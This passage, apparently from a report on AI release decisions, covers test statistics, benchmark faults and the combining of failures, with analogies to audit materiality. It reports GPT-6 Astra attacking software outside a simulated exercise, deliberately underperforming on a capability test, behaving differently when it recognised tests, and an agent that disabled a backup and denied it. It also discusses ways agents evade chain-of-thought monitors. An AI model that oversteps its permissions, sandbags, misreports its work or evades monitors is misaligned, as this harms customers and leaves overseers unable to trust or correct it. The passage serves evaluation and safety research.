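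The developer would still have to test the fix. OpenAI gives its agents a policy that lists when they must stop for the user's approval. OpenAI reports that in simulated workplaces, this policy cut Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An instruction could even make concealment more common, because an agent that broke the explicit rule might hide having done so. The evaluators should therefore read another 400 records before the release.

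Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. A developer can reasonably weigh the computing and delay a fix requires when a failure is too small to block a release by itself, but it shouldn't be able to use them to excuse a failure serious enough to block one.

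### Three disputes

People may disagree about this model because some trust its scores and others don't. Its biology score is two points below a threshold, but another scoring method would put it above. The score could also be too low because the model deliberately underperformed. When testers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

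They may also disagree about whether to judge the failures together. Each score is within its limit, but the unauthorized actions are at 80% of theirs and the biology score is almost at the threshold. Someone who looks at each result separately sees three passes and one odd incident, but taken together the results show an agent that oversteps more often than the last one and sometimes lies about it. None of the developer's limits covers that combination.

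Finally, two competent reviewers could accept the same scores, weigh them as a whole and still disagree. One might read the statement about the backup as a careless summary, and the other as a lie. People have already disagreed in this way about Astra. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment are unjustified and that some of the behavior OpenAI presents as good news may be a warning sign.

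## How well test scores measure real danger

A test score can be wrong by chance, or because the test does not measure the danger that matters. Running more trials reduces chance errors but does not fix a badly designed test. Fixed limits and comparisons with earlier models both rely on scores, so either kind of error can lead a developer to release a dangerous model or block a safe one.

### Chance and the size of the test

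Suppose a coding agent has a 1% limit on unauthorized actions and exceeds its permissions in 40 of 5,000 test tasks, or 0.8%. Another 5,000 tasks would probably give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of such tests. For a measured rate *p* in *n* trials, the usual approximation is:

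*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For this agent, the interval runs from about 0.55% to 1.05%. The agent passes if only the measured rate has to be below the limit, but fails if the top of the interval must be below it too. With 80 failures in 10,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 0.63% to 0.97%, and the agent would pass under either rule.

The formula does not work when a test finds no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the developer had proved that the agent never fails. The rule of three covers this case. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about that value. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and showing that it is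 below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

Running 30,000 long agent tasks may be too expensive, even though 30,000 short questions are affordable. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run through a simulated company network, built by the UK's AISI, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost $1.5 million and take 18 years if done one after another.

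AISI ran the test 12 times, and the model broke in every time. This is enough to show that the model has a dangerous ability under the conditions of the test. If the model had never broken in, the result would have been weak evidence of safety, because 12 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as 22%.

### Which number has to pass

If only the measured failure rate has to be below the limit, a developer benefits from testing less. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.5% has a 47% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure. If the upper confidence bound has to be below the limit instead, 50 tasks without a failure are not enough, since they show only that the true rate is below about 6%.

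Requiring the upper bound to fall within the limit can also hold back good models. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% is well within a 1% limit, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 tasks, and one failure would push the upper bound above 1%. If the developer planned on 1,000 tasks instead, it could allow up to four failures, and the same agent would pass about 95% of the time.

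The developer should choose the number of tasks beforehand, because adding tasks until the model passes amounts to rerunning a failed test. Stopping once the estimate is precise enough is less open to abuse. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

The measured rate may be good enough for failures that do little damage. For severe failures, the upper bound on that rate should also meet the threshold, because otherwise the public bears the risk when a test is too small.

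Both formulas assume that trials are independent and resemble the situations the developer cares about. Apollo Research's 20,000 clean control runs with GPT-6 Astra put the rate of falsified data below 0.015%, but only for that simulated task and prompts that explained the harm.

### Faulty questions and faulty graders

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent checked each task's instructions, setup and grading rules for faults such as a missing requirement, a tool the task needs but the environment lacks, or a grader that rejects correct answers.

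The agent reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was lowest for mathematics benchmarks, at 13.2%, and highest for the 22 safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2%. About half of the faults in safety benchmarks concerned grading, which often relies on another language model's judgment.

The auditing agent also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with lists of known faults in three software and science benchmarks, and only 41% to 58% clearly matched a listed fault. The lists were incomplete, so some of the other findings may have been correct. None of the lists covered a safety benchmark, so the 42.2% is a rough figure. If only half of the reports behind it were right, about a fifth of the safety tasks would still be seriously flawed.

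Faults like these can make a dangerous model look safe. If the grader rejects correct answers to a quarter of the questions on a biology test, a model that answers every question correctly will score 75% and stay below an 80% threshold. Comparing two models on the same test helps, since both face the same bad questions, but the faults can still change which model scores higher. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from two coding benchmarks, average scores rose by nearly 10% and some models changed places in the rankings.

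People who check benchmarks can be misled too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, edited the questions in five safety benchmarks to test whether the scores of two small open models changed only when they should. On two benchmarks, one kind of edit never reached the models because the scoring program built its own version of each question. The results would have made the models look perfectly consistent. Elsewhere, a program that extracted one model's answers could read only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong. Li and colleagues also introduced a new fault while fixing an old one.

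The study covers only two models, so it cannot show how common such faults are. But none of these faults was visible in the final numbers, so a regulator who receives a table of scores should also ask for a sample of the raw answers and check by hand how the developer scored them.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

A failure rate can also depend heavily on the details of a test, as AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows. In several incidents in 2026, AI models given a cybersecurity exercise attacked real software projects outside it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models would do the same in a simulation. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's systems rely on.

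AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested Astra before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity turned off. In each scenario, Astra is partway through a difficult exercise. Its instructions list the parts of a network that it may attack, its earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulates the network and the outside world, so no real system is at risk.

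A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and AISI ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. Language models graded the records, and researchers checked the grading. For closer analysis, AISI used the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early testing.

| Test | Model | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | GPT-6 Astra | 29% |
| Main test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% |
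| Main test, fewer scenarios | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Ten selected scenarios | GPT-6 Astra | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Ten selected scenarios, clearer instructions | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| Earlier version of the test | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Earlier version, clearer instructions | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

In the first five rows, an attack means the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project. These rates are minimums because some runs ended before the model could try.

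News reports have given Astra's result as both 29.2% and 60 of 499, but the figures come from different versions of the test. Constantin (2026) gives 29.2% as the unrounded result of the main test, along with 6.3% for Sol, in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Souly and colleagues do not state how many runs these percentages are based on, though 100 scenarios run five times each would make 500. The 60 of 499 comes from OpenAI's system card, which reports an earlier version of the test, before AISI made the simulation more realistic.

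The clearer instructions added one sentence, which told the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten selected scenarios, that sentence cut the attack rate from 52% to 8%. With a limit of 10%, Astra would fail with the original instructions and pass with the clearer ones. If the upper bound had to be below 10%, Astra would fail even with the clearer instructions, because with 49 runs the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Even that range is too narrow, since five runs of the same scenario are not fully independent.

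Whether 52% or 8% is the better guide depends on what customers write. A developer could easily add the sentence to its agent's standard instructions and test the agent that way. It should not sell the agent to customers who write less careful instructions than the ones used in testing.

The test had no human supervisor, which also affected the result. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply was an automated message telling it to continue and use its best judgment, which Astra treated as permission in 44% of runs. A person could have refused, so the test may overstate the danger of a supervised agent. It better reflects what happens when an agent works alone overnight.

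### Opposite results from similar tests

OpenAI had already tested for similar behavior and found Astra safer than Sol. It added a tempting target outside the assigned task to very hard hacking exercises. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's test, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. If a developer had required Astra to be no worse than Sol, OpenAI's result would have allowed its release and AISI's would have blocked it.

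OpenAI's test planted two services in the exercise, and the company warned that a rate of zero there was limited evidence about other tasks. Astra may reliably leave such services alone but not software projects on the internet. Developers therefore should not treat one test as a general measure of whether a model stays within its instructions.

### Real or simulated?

Astra's written reasoning often discussed whether the exercise was real, and people can interpret its attacks in two ways.

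Astra may have attacked because it believed nobody would be hurt. It correctly spotted errors in the simulation and sometimes cited them as a reason to attack. It also mentioned the simulation more often than the earlier models did, which may explain part of the increase from 6% to 29%. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognizes as fake, its results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

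The other interpretation is that Astra would sometimes attack real targets too. Within a single run, it often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and in some runs it attacked a target it had called likely to be real. It often wrote that it should treat the environment as real despite its doubts, then sometimes attacked anyway. Some of its evidence was also wrong; for example, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake after miscounting it as 63. Souly and colleagues add that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise under either interpretation.

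AISI could not determine how much the model's suspicions affected its behavior. The second interpretation deserves more weight in a release decision, because a model that often misjudges what is real cannot be trusted to attack only simulations. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then acted outside their instructions. The attack rate also rose from 12% to 29% after AISI made the simulation more realistic, whereas we would expect it to fall if Astra attacked only when it recognized the simulation. This is weak evidence, since the two versions may have differed in other ways.

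### When models recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual. Suppose it recognizes a share *a* of the test runs and never misbehaves in those. The measured failure rate is then (1 − *a*) times the rate in the runs it doesn't recognize as tests. The true rate is therefore twice the measured rate if the model recognizes half of the runs, and 20 times the measured rate if it recognizes 95%.

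Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. If Astra had recognized half of the 20,000 control runs as tests, only 10,000 would be informative, and the upper bound would double to 0.03%. If it had recognized 95%, the bound would be 0.3%. The true share is unknown because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

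One remedy is to build tests from real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed its staff's coding tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those runs, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios but more often than Sol, which did so in 2.8%. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it recognized the test more often.

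OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook Astra's simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But as models improve, evaluators will find it harder to disguise tests. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

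### Testing with safeguards off

Astra's cyber classifiers were off during the test, and AISI thought they would probably have blocked much of the behavior. The 29% therefore doesn't measure how often the public version would complete such attacks, even in these scenarios. If the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, about 1.5% of runs would still involve a completed attack. To get below 0.1%, the classifiers would have to stop more than 99.6% of them.

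The same caution applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 break-ins to the simulated company network. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and, according to Thesis9, a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, such as in public use.

Test conditions can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI reports that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an agent can use, and that agents succeed more often at cyber tasks when the limit is higher. A determined attacker might use more computing power than the evaluator did.

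A developer needs test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without them show how much danger the safeguards have to prevent, and what could happen if someone got around them or stole the model. Tests with them are a better guide to residual risk. A developer that compared a score from one kind of test with a limit meant for the other would block some models needlessly and release some dangerous ones.

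### Checking scores against what happens after release

People who disagree about a test could settle much of their dispute by comparing its predictions with what models do after release. Many recent tests, however, were designed in response to past incidents. OpenAI developed its planted-target test after the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI based its scenarios on past attacks. Such tests can show whether a new model would repeat a known failure, but not how well they predict new kinds of failure.

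Incident counts can mislead unless they account for how much a system is used and under what conditions. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. American crash reports do not adjust for how far each company's cars have driven, so a company can look more dangerous simply because its cars drive more. Records of how often test cars' automation disengaged are also hard to compare, because companies choose different routes and conditions. A study of Waymo's cars did better by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers, though the comparison still depended on matching the roads and driving conditions.

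Comparing AI models' incident records requires knowing how many tasks each model performed and of what type. A model with ten serious incidents in a billion tasks has a much better record than one with two in 10 million, provided that the tasks are similar and people are equally likely to notice and report a failure. Developers should also count blocked attempts at misbehavior, because if a monitor stops most of them, a model may cause few incidents even though it misbehaves as often as the tests predicted.

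OpenAI could run such a check on Astra. Its simulation of staff coding work produced serious flags in 0.063% of tasks. If the company applied the same monitor to 100,000 comparable real tasks, it should expect about 63 serious flags, or between about 37 and 89 after allowing for chance in both samples. A count of 200 would show that the simulation had badly understated the problem. The tasks would have to come from OpenAI's own staff, because the company warns that the simulation is not a direct measure of safety among outside customers. The check would also miss any misconduct that the monitor misses in both settings.

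OpenAI reports one partial check of this kind. Its models reasoned about being graded or monitored almost equally often in real use and in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it does not show that the forecast of serious misconduct is accurate.

Even a thorough check would cover only released models, so it could not show that a limit was blocking harmless ones. Developers could get some evidence of that by giving a few closely monitored users access to a model that narrowly failed to meet a limit, as long as the possible harm was small and reversible.

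This approach works best for common failures, such as deleted files or false reports of finished work. Catastrophes may be too rare to appear in any record of use, and nobody should wait for one to find out whether a test was accurate. For these, developers can check smaller predictions that the safety argument depends on, such as whether classifiers stop as large a share of real attacks as they did in testing.

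## When small failures add up to a reason to stop

A developer who judges each score separately can miss a reason to stop a release, even if the scores are accurate. Auditors often find many errors that are too small to matter individually, and they have detailed rules for deciding whether those errors matter together.

### How auditors combine errors

Under SAB 99, an error that is material by itself remains material even if another error offsets it. Companies and auditors must judge each error both alone and together with the others that affect the same subtotal or total, because individually harmless errors can mislead a reader when combined. The SEC staff asked them to be particularly careful when offsetting an estimate against an exact figure. Suppose a company has overstated its sales by exactly $500,000 and thinks it has set aside about $500,000 too much for a lawsuit. The two errors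 seem to cancel, but the lawsuit could easily cost $1 million more than the company expects.

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) also covers errors that have no monetary amount, such as a misleading description of an accounting policy. Auditors cannot add these together, but they must still judge them collectively. They may ask whether the same kind of error recurs, and whether several errors affect a reader's understanding of the same matter. They also consider whether the cause of an error, such as a breakdown in the company's controls, could have produced others. Offsetting small errors within one account may be acceptable, but the auditor must first consider whether that account contains other undetected errors.

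### Leaving room for undetected errors

Auditors check only a sample of a company's records, so they expect to miss some errors. To allow for these, they use a working limit called performance materiality or, in the United States, tolerable misstatement. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 11*, this limit should be low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors together are unlikely to be material.

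The manufacturer in the earlier example had a materiality of $2 million and a working limit of $1.5 million. If the auditor's tests reliably caught only errors of $2 million or more, they could miss a $1.8 million error in the inventory. If management also refused to correct $300,000 of smaller errors, the total would be $2.1 million, which is material. If the tests instead reliably caught errors of $1.5 million or more, a single missed error and the same $300,000 would total less than $1.8 million.

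The auditor also counts errors that a sample implies. If a $10 million sample of invoices contains $50,000 of errors, the best estimate for all $80 million is $400,000. When the running total of errors approaches materiality, the auditor has to consider doing more work, because a fairly small undetected error could push the total over the threshold.

An AI developer could use a working limit too. Suppose the limit on unauthorized actions is 1% of tasks, and the grading program detects only 80% of these actions. A measured rate of 0.9% would then mean a true rate of about 1.1%, which is over the limit. With a working limit of 0.75%, a model that just passed would have a true rate of about 0.94%. This margin covers only the failures that the grading program misses, so the developer still needs a confidence interval to allow for chance.

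### One failure in 100,000 tasks

If an agent destroys a file in one of every 100,000 tasks and customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will destroy about 100 files a day. A developer that tested it on 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no destroyed files.

Small differences between good models also become large at this scale. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on up to a million variations of simple math problems. On one type of problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. A test of 1,000 questions would rarely reveal this difference, but at ten million questions a day, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would make about 3,600 more mistakes each day.

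A large total is not always a reason to stop a release. Ten million tasks also bring great benefit, and people doing the same work might have destroyed more files. The total matters more when the people harmed get none of the benefit, or when a single failure could be catastrophic. It also matters whether the failures are spread out over time. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a change to a popular website could cause a month's worth of failures in an afternoon.

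### Several kinds of failure

A model can also stay within every limit and still fail too often overall. Suppose an agent has five kinds of failure, each occurring in 0.8% of tasks, and the limit for each is 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance that a task has at least one failure is 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 3.9%.

If the five failures always happen together, only 0.8% of tasks are affected, but each of those tasks has all five. An agent that exceeds its permissions, deletes a file and leaves both facts out of its report does more harm than three agents that each do one of these things. The developer can measure how the failures overlap by checking every test task for all five. It can then set two more limits, one on the share of tasks with any failure and a stricter one on the share with several.

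### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often rely on several safeguards because an attack that gets past one may not get past the next. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through.

Safeguards' misses usually overlap in part. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, including the same 2%, which use a code that none of them can read. If their other misses are independent, just over 2% of attacks get past all three, about 20 times the 0.1% that would if all the misses were independent. The developer can test for this overlap by sending the same 1,000 attacks through all three safeguards together. About one should get through if the misses are independent, and about 20 if the safeguards share this blind spot. Real attackers may succeed more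 often than the test suggests, since they will look for attacks that get past all three.

Monitors for misbehaving agents can share a weakness. If three monitors all read a model's chain of thought, the model may get past all of them by leaving incriminating information out of it.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test for

A model may refuse a prompt almost every time and still give a harmful answer once in thousands of tries, so an ordinary test may never reveal the failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that each prompt in a small test produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They then take the ten highest values and extend the trend to predict the highest value among many more prompts.

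The trend comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods. If *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt in *n*, then −log(−log *p*) should rise in a straight line with log *n*. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 100 tries (10⁻²). If the trend holds, the exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would produce a harmful answer once in ten tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in three. A developer that tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

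Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Most of the experiments measured only the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because counting every harmful answer would have taken far more computing.

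Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives rare harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the model itself. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. The method requires access to the model's weights.

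Angell and colleagues also show that trying each request only once can miss most failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For another model, rephrasing one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%.

A forecast also depends on the test containing the right kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones and colleagues' method to toxic prompts from real users to forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If one prompt in 5,000 uses a certain trick, a random test of 1,000 prompts has about an 82% chance of containing none,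 but 100,000 prompts from real use will contain about 20.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. This greatly reduced the forecast error in their experiments, but they had to prevent the training from making the model worse. In a run without that protection, the forecast improved, but the highest chance that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

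For more common failures, OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations with the new model, much as it replayed its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior over several releases. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. For that model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same, although they did better for most of the rates that changed substantially.

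According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would happen almost 50 times a day.

Outside evaluators often lack access to past conversations and the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It finds the prompts with the most extreme results, searches near them for worse ones, and multiplies the proportions of prompts that pass each stage. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the estimated probability of the final behavior is one in 1,000. The method used as few as 200 queries to estimate the chance of extremely long responses. However, the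 probabilities apply to artificial prompts, so they can help compare models but not predict how often customers will see a failure.

Developers also need examples of rare failures to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples. No earlier training method beat the simple approach of sampling until the failure appears and then training a copy of the model on those samples, so developers still have to find some examples through slow, repeated sampling.

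A forecast well above the limit is a good reason to delay release and investigate, but a forecast below it is weak evidence of safety when the method can be wrong by a factor of 50 and the test may lack the most dangerous prompts. A developer choosing between methods should therefore care more about underestimates than overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily.

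### Failures that share no unit

These methods mostly estimate one kind of failure at a time. Combining different kinds is harder because, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out, the probability of failure, the rate of events and the expected severity are different quantities. For example, a failure rate of 0.6% of tasks can't be added to one of 8% of attacks.

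Auditors' approach to errors without amounts suggests grouping failures before judging them. A developer could group them by cause, by victim or by the safety claim they weaken. Here are five invented failures of an office agent:

| Failure | Likely cause | Who is harmed | Safety claim it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it ran checks that it skipped | Training rewards work that looks finished | The customer | People will notice and undo mistakes |
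| Leaves changes out of its summary | Training rewards work that looks finished | The customer | People will notice and undo mistakes |
| A monitor misses destructive commands | The monitor has seen few examples | The customer | People will notice and undo mistakes |
| Obeys instructions hidden in web pages | Weak resistance to prompt injection | The customer's clients | The agent obeys only its user |
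| Emails files to the wrong person | The agent confuses similar names | The customer's clients | The agent keeps data private |

Grouping by cause puts the first two failures together and suggests that one repair might fix both. Grouping by victim puts the last two together, because both could expose the data of clients who never agreed to use the agent. Grouping by safety claim puts the first three together. This is usually the most helpful for a release decision, since the case for release depends on those claims.

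The developer can often measure the failures in such a group in a common unit, which here could be the share of tasks in which the agent does damage and nobody notices. Suppose the agent runs a destructive command in 0.5% of tasks, the monitor misses 8% of these commands, and the agent's summary omits 10% of them. If the misses and omissions are independent, damage goes unnoticed in 0.004% of tasks, or 400 times a day at ten million tasks a day. If the summary omits every command that the monitor misses, damage goes unnoticed 4,000 times a day.

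A critic who wants to stop a release can group enough unrelated failures to make any model look dangerous, and a developer who wants to proceed can split a serious problem into pieces that each look trivial. Developers should therefore write down their safety claims, and which tests bear on each, before they see the results. If a test reveals a new kind of failure, they can still add it to a group, with a written reason.

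### Better behaved but harder to monitor

The auditors' offsetting rule also suggests how OpenAI could have judged GPT-6 Astra, which drew fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. OpenAI weighed the two changes together. Under the auditors' rule, it would first ask whether it should release a model that behaves like Sol but reveals as little in its reasoning as Astra. If not, Astra's better behavior would not make up for being harder to monitor.

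Whether the decline is serious enough to defeat a safety claim depends on the claim. By itself, it probably does not defeat the claim that monitors will catch destructive actions, because they can often do so without reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggested that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

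Another claim is that evaluators would notice if a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to, which directly weakens the claim. In cybersecurity, this weakness may not matter much, because OpenAI already treated Astra as having reached Critical, the company's highest threshold. But in biology or AI self-improvement, a model that deliberately did badly could seem to need weaker safeguards than it does. For those tests, the decline looks material, and a lower rate of unauthorized actions doesn't make up for it. OpenAI would need another way to check the scores, such as training a copy of the model to do its best.

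Some offsetting is reasonable. If a new agent accidentally deletes fewer files but accidentally overwrites more, the developer can compare the totals, because the same customers suffer the same kind of loss. The developer should still check for undetected cases first, as an auditor would before offsetting errors within a single account.

### Failures that arise by chance

Developers can fairly object that a model will fail some tests by chance if they run enough of them. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent tests, and a model that is fit for release has a 5% chance of failing each. It will fail five on average and has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one, so a rule that blocked release after any failure would block almost every such model.

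The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence of failure on each test. With 100 tests, the developer could count a result as a failure only if a model exactly at the limit would do at least that badly less than 0.05% of the time, instead of 5%. The chance of any false alarm would then be at most 5%, but the developer would miss more real failures. If a model's true failure rate is 1.3% and the limit is 1%, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about an 87% chance of catching the failure under the 5% rule and about a 34% chance under the 0.05% rule. That loss of sensitivity may be acceptable for minor failures but not for severe ones.

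It is often better for the developer to rerun each failed test once on a larger set of new tasks and publish both results. A model that failed by chance will usually pass the second test, while one with a real problem will usually fail again. The developer should decide the size of the second test beforehand too.

The number and pattern of failures are also evidence. If a model fit for release should fail about five of 100 tests, 12 failures would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even five failures would be suspicious if they all came from the same ten tests of honesty, because that would happen by chance only about once in 16,000 times. However, someone who noticed this pattern after seeing the results could have noticed one in any of ten groups, so a fairer figure is about one in 1,600. This is another reason to choose the groups in advance.

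A failure rate can exceed a limit by chance. But if an agent turned off a backup and denied it, that still happened, and the only uncertainty is how often it would happen again. Chance can also help a bad model pass, so a developer that dismisses its worst results as bad luck should be equally suspicious of its best ones.

### Deciding which failures to combine

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement about which failures belong together. If a developer checks each task for every kind of failure, it can see which ones coincide. If two failures each occur in 0.8% of tasks and are independent, they should occur together in about six of every 100,000 tasks. If they occur together in 200, they are clearly related, and the developer should not treat them as separate small problems.

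Two failures can occur together without a common cause, because both might be more common in difficult tasks. The developer can test for a common cause by fixing one failure and measuring the other. If training the agent to stop claiming checks it skipped also makes it report more of its changes, the two failures probably had a common cause. If its reporting doesn't improve, they probably need separate fixes, though the developer may still have to judge them together because they weaken the same safety claim.

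Records from real use could show which combinations of failures do the most harm. Williams and colleagues forecast each of their 20 categories separately, but a developer could use the same kind of replay to count conversations with more than one failure, then compare that count with what happens after release. For serious incidents, the developer could also record every safeguard that failed and whether a single cause defeated several of them. If most serious incidents involved two or three failures that were each small enough to pass their own test, that would be a strong argument for limits on combinations.

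## How much experts agree on what is serious

Most of a release decision takes judgment, including deciding which failures to combine. If reviewers disagree about whether the office agent lied about the backup, the verdict may depend on which reviewer the developer asks.

Some reviewers may be too strict and others too lenient, or they may all err in the same direction. Adding reviewers helps in the first case. If each reviewer independently reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. But if all the reviewers play down a failure because the launch is a week away, adding more makes the company more confident in the wrong verdict.

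The best evidence on both problems comes from accounting.

### Large errors that managers called immaterial

The SEC sometimes asks a company to explain why it judged an error immaterial, and later publishes the correspondence. Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019), in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied 108 of these exchanges, about errors that companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The error misstated at least one period's earnings by at least 23.7% in about half of the cases, and by at least 7.9% in about three quarters. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold. The food company Sara Lee, for example, sent the SEC 13 pages arguing that errors above 5% of net income in several periods would not have influenced a reasonable person, and the SEC asked nothing further.

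Managers mostly admitted how large the errors were, but often argued that earnings had been unusually low in that period, which makes an error look larger as a percentage. This can be a fair point. An error of $500,000 is 25% of a $2 million profit, but only 1.25% of the $40 million that the company earns in a normal year. When Acito and colleagues compared these claims with the companies' results in other periods, 17% to 26% of the claims looked suspect, and the SEC challenged none of them.

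Managers also differed in how they used SAB 99's qualitative factors. Of their explanations, 52% mentioned all nine factors and 10% mentioned none. In about 40%, managers conceded that at least one factor counted against them and still called the error immaterial. The guidance doesn't say how much weight each factor deserves, so they may have been right, but two managers could also go through the same list and reach opposite conclusions.

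These cases are not typical, because the SEC asked about only 4% of the errors in the database that Acito and colleagues used, and it tended to pick larger and more complicated ones. Across the whole database, errors exceeded 5% of earnings in 12.6% of the affected years when companies corrected them in the current year's accounts, and in 25.9% when companies revised earlier years instead. Auditors seem to be more lenient about accounts that are already published. AI developers may be tempted to be similarly lenient about a fault they discover in a model that customers already use.

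### How much auditors' figures vary

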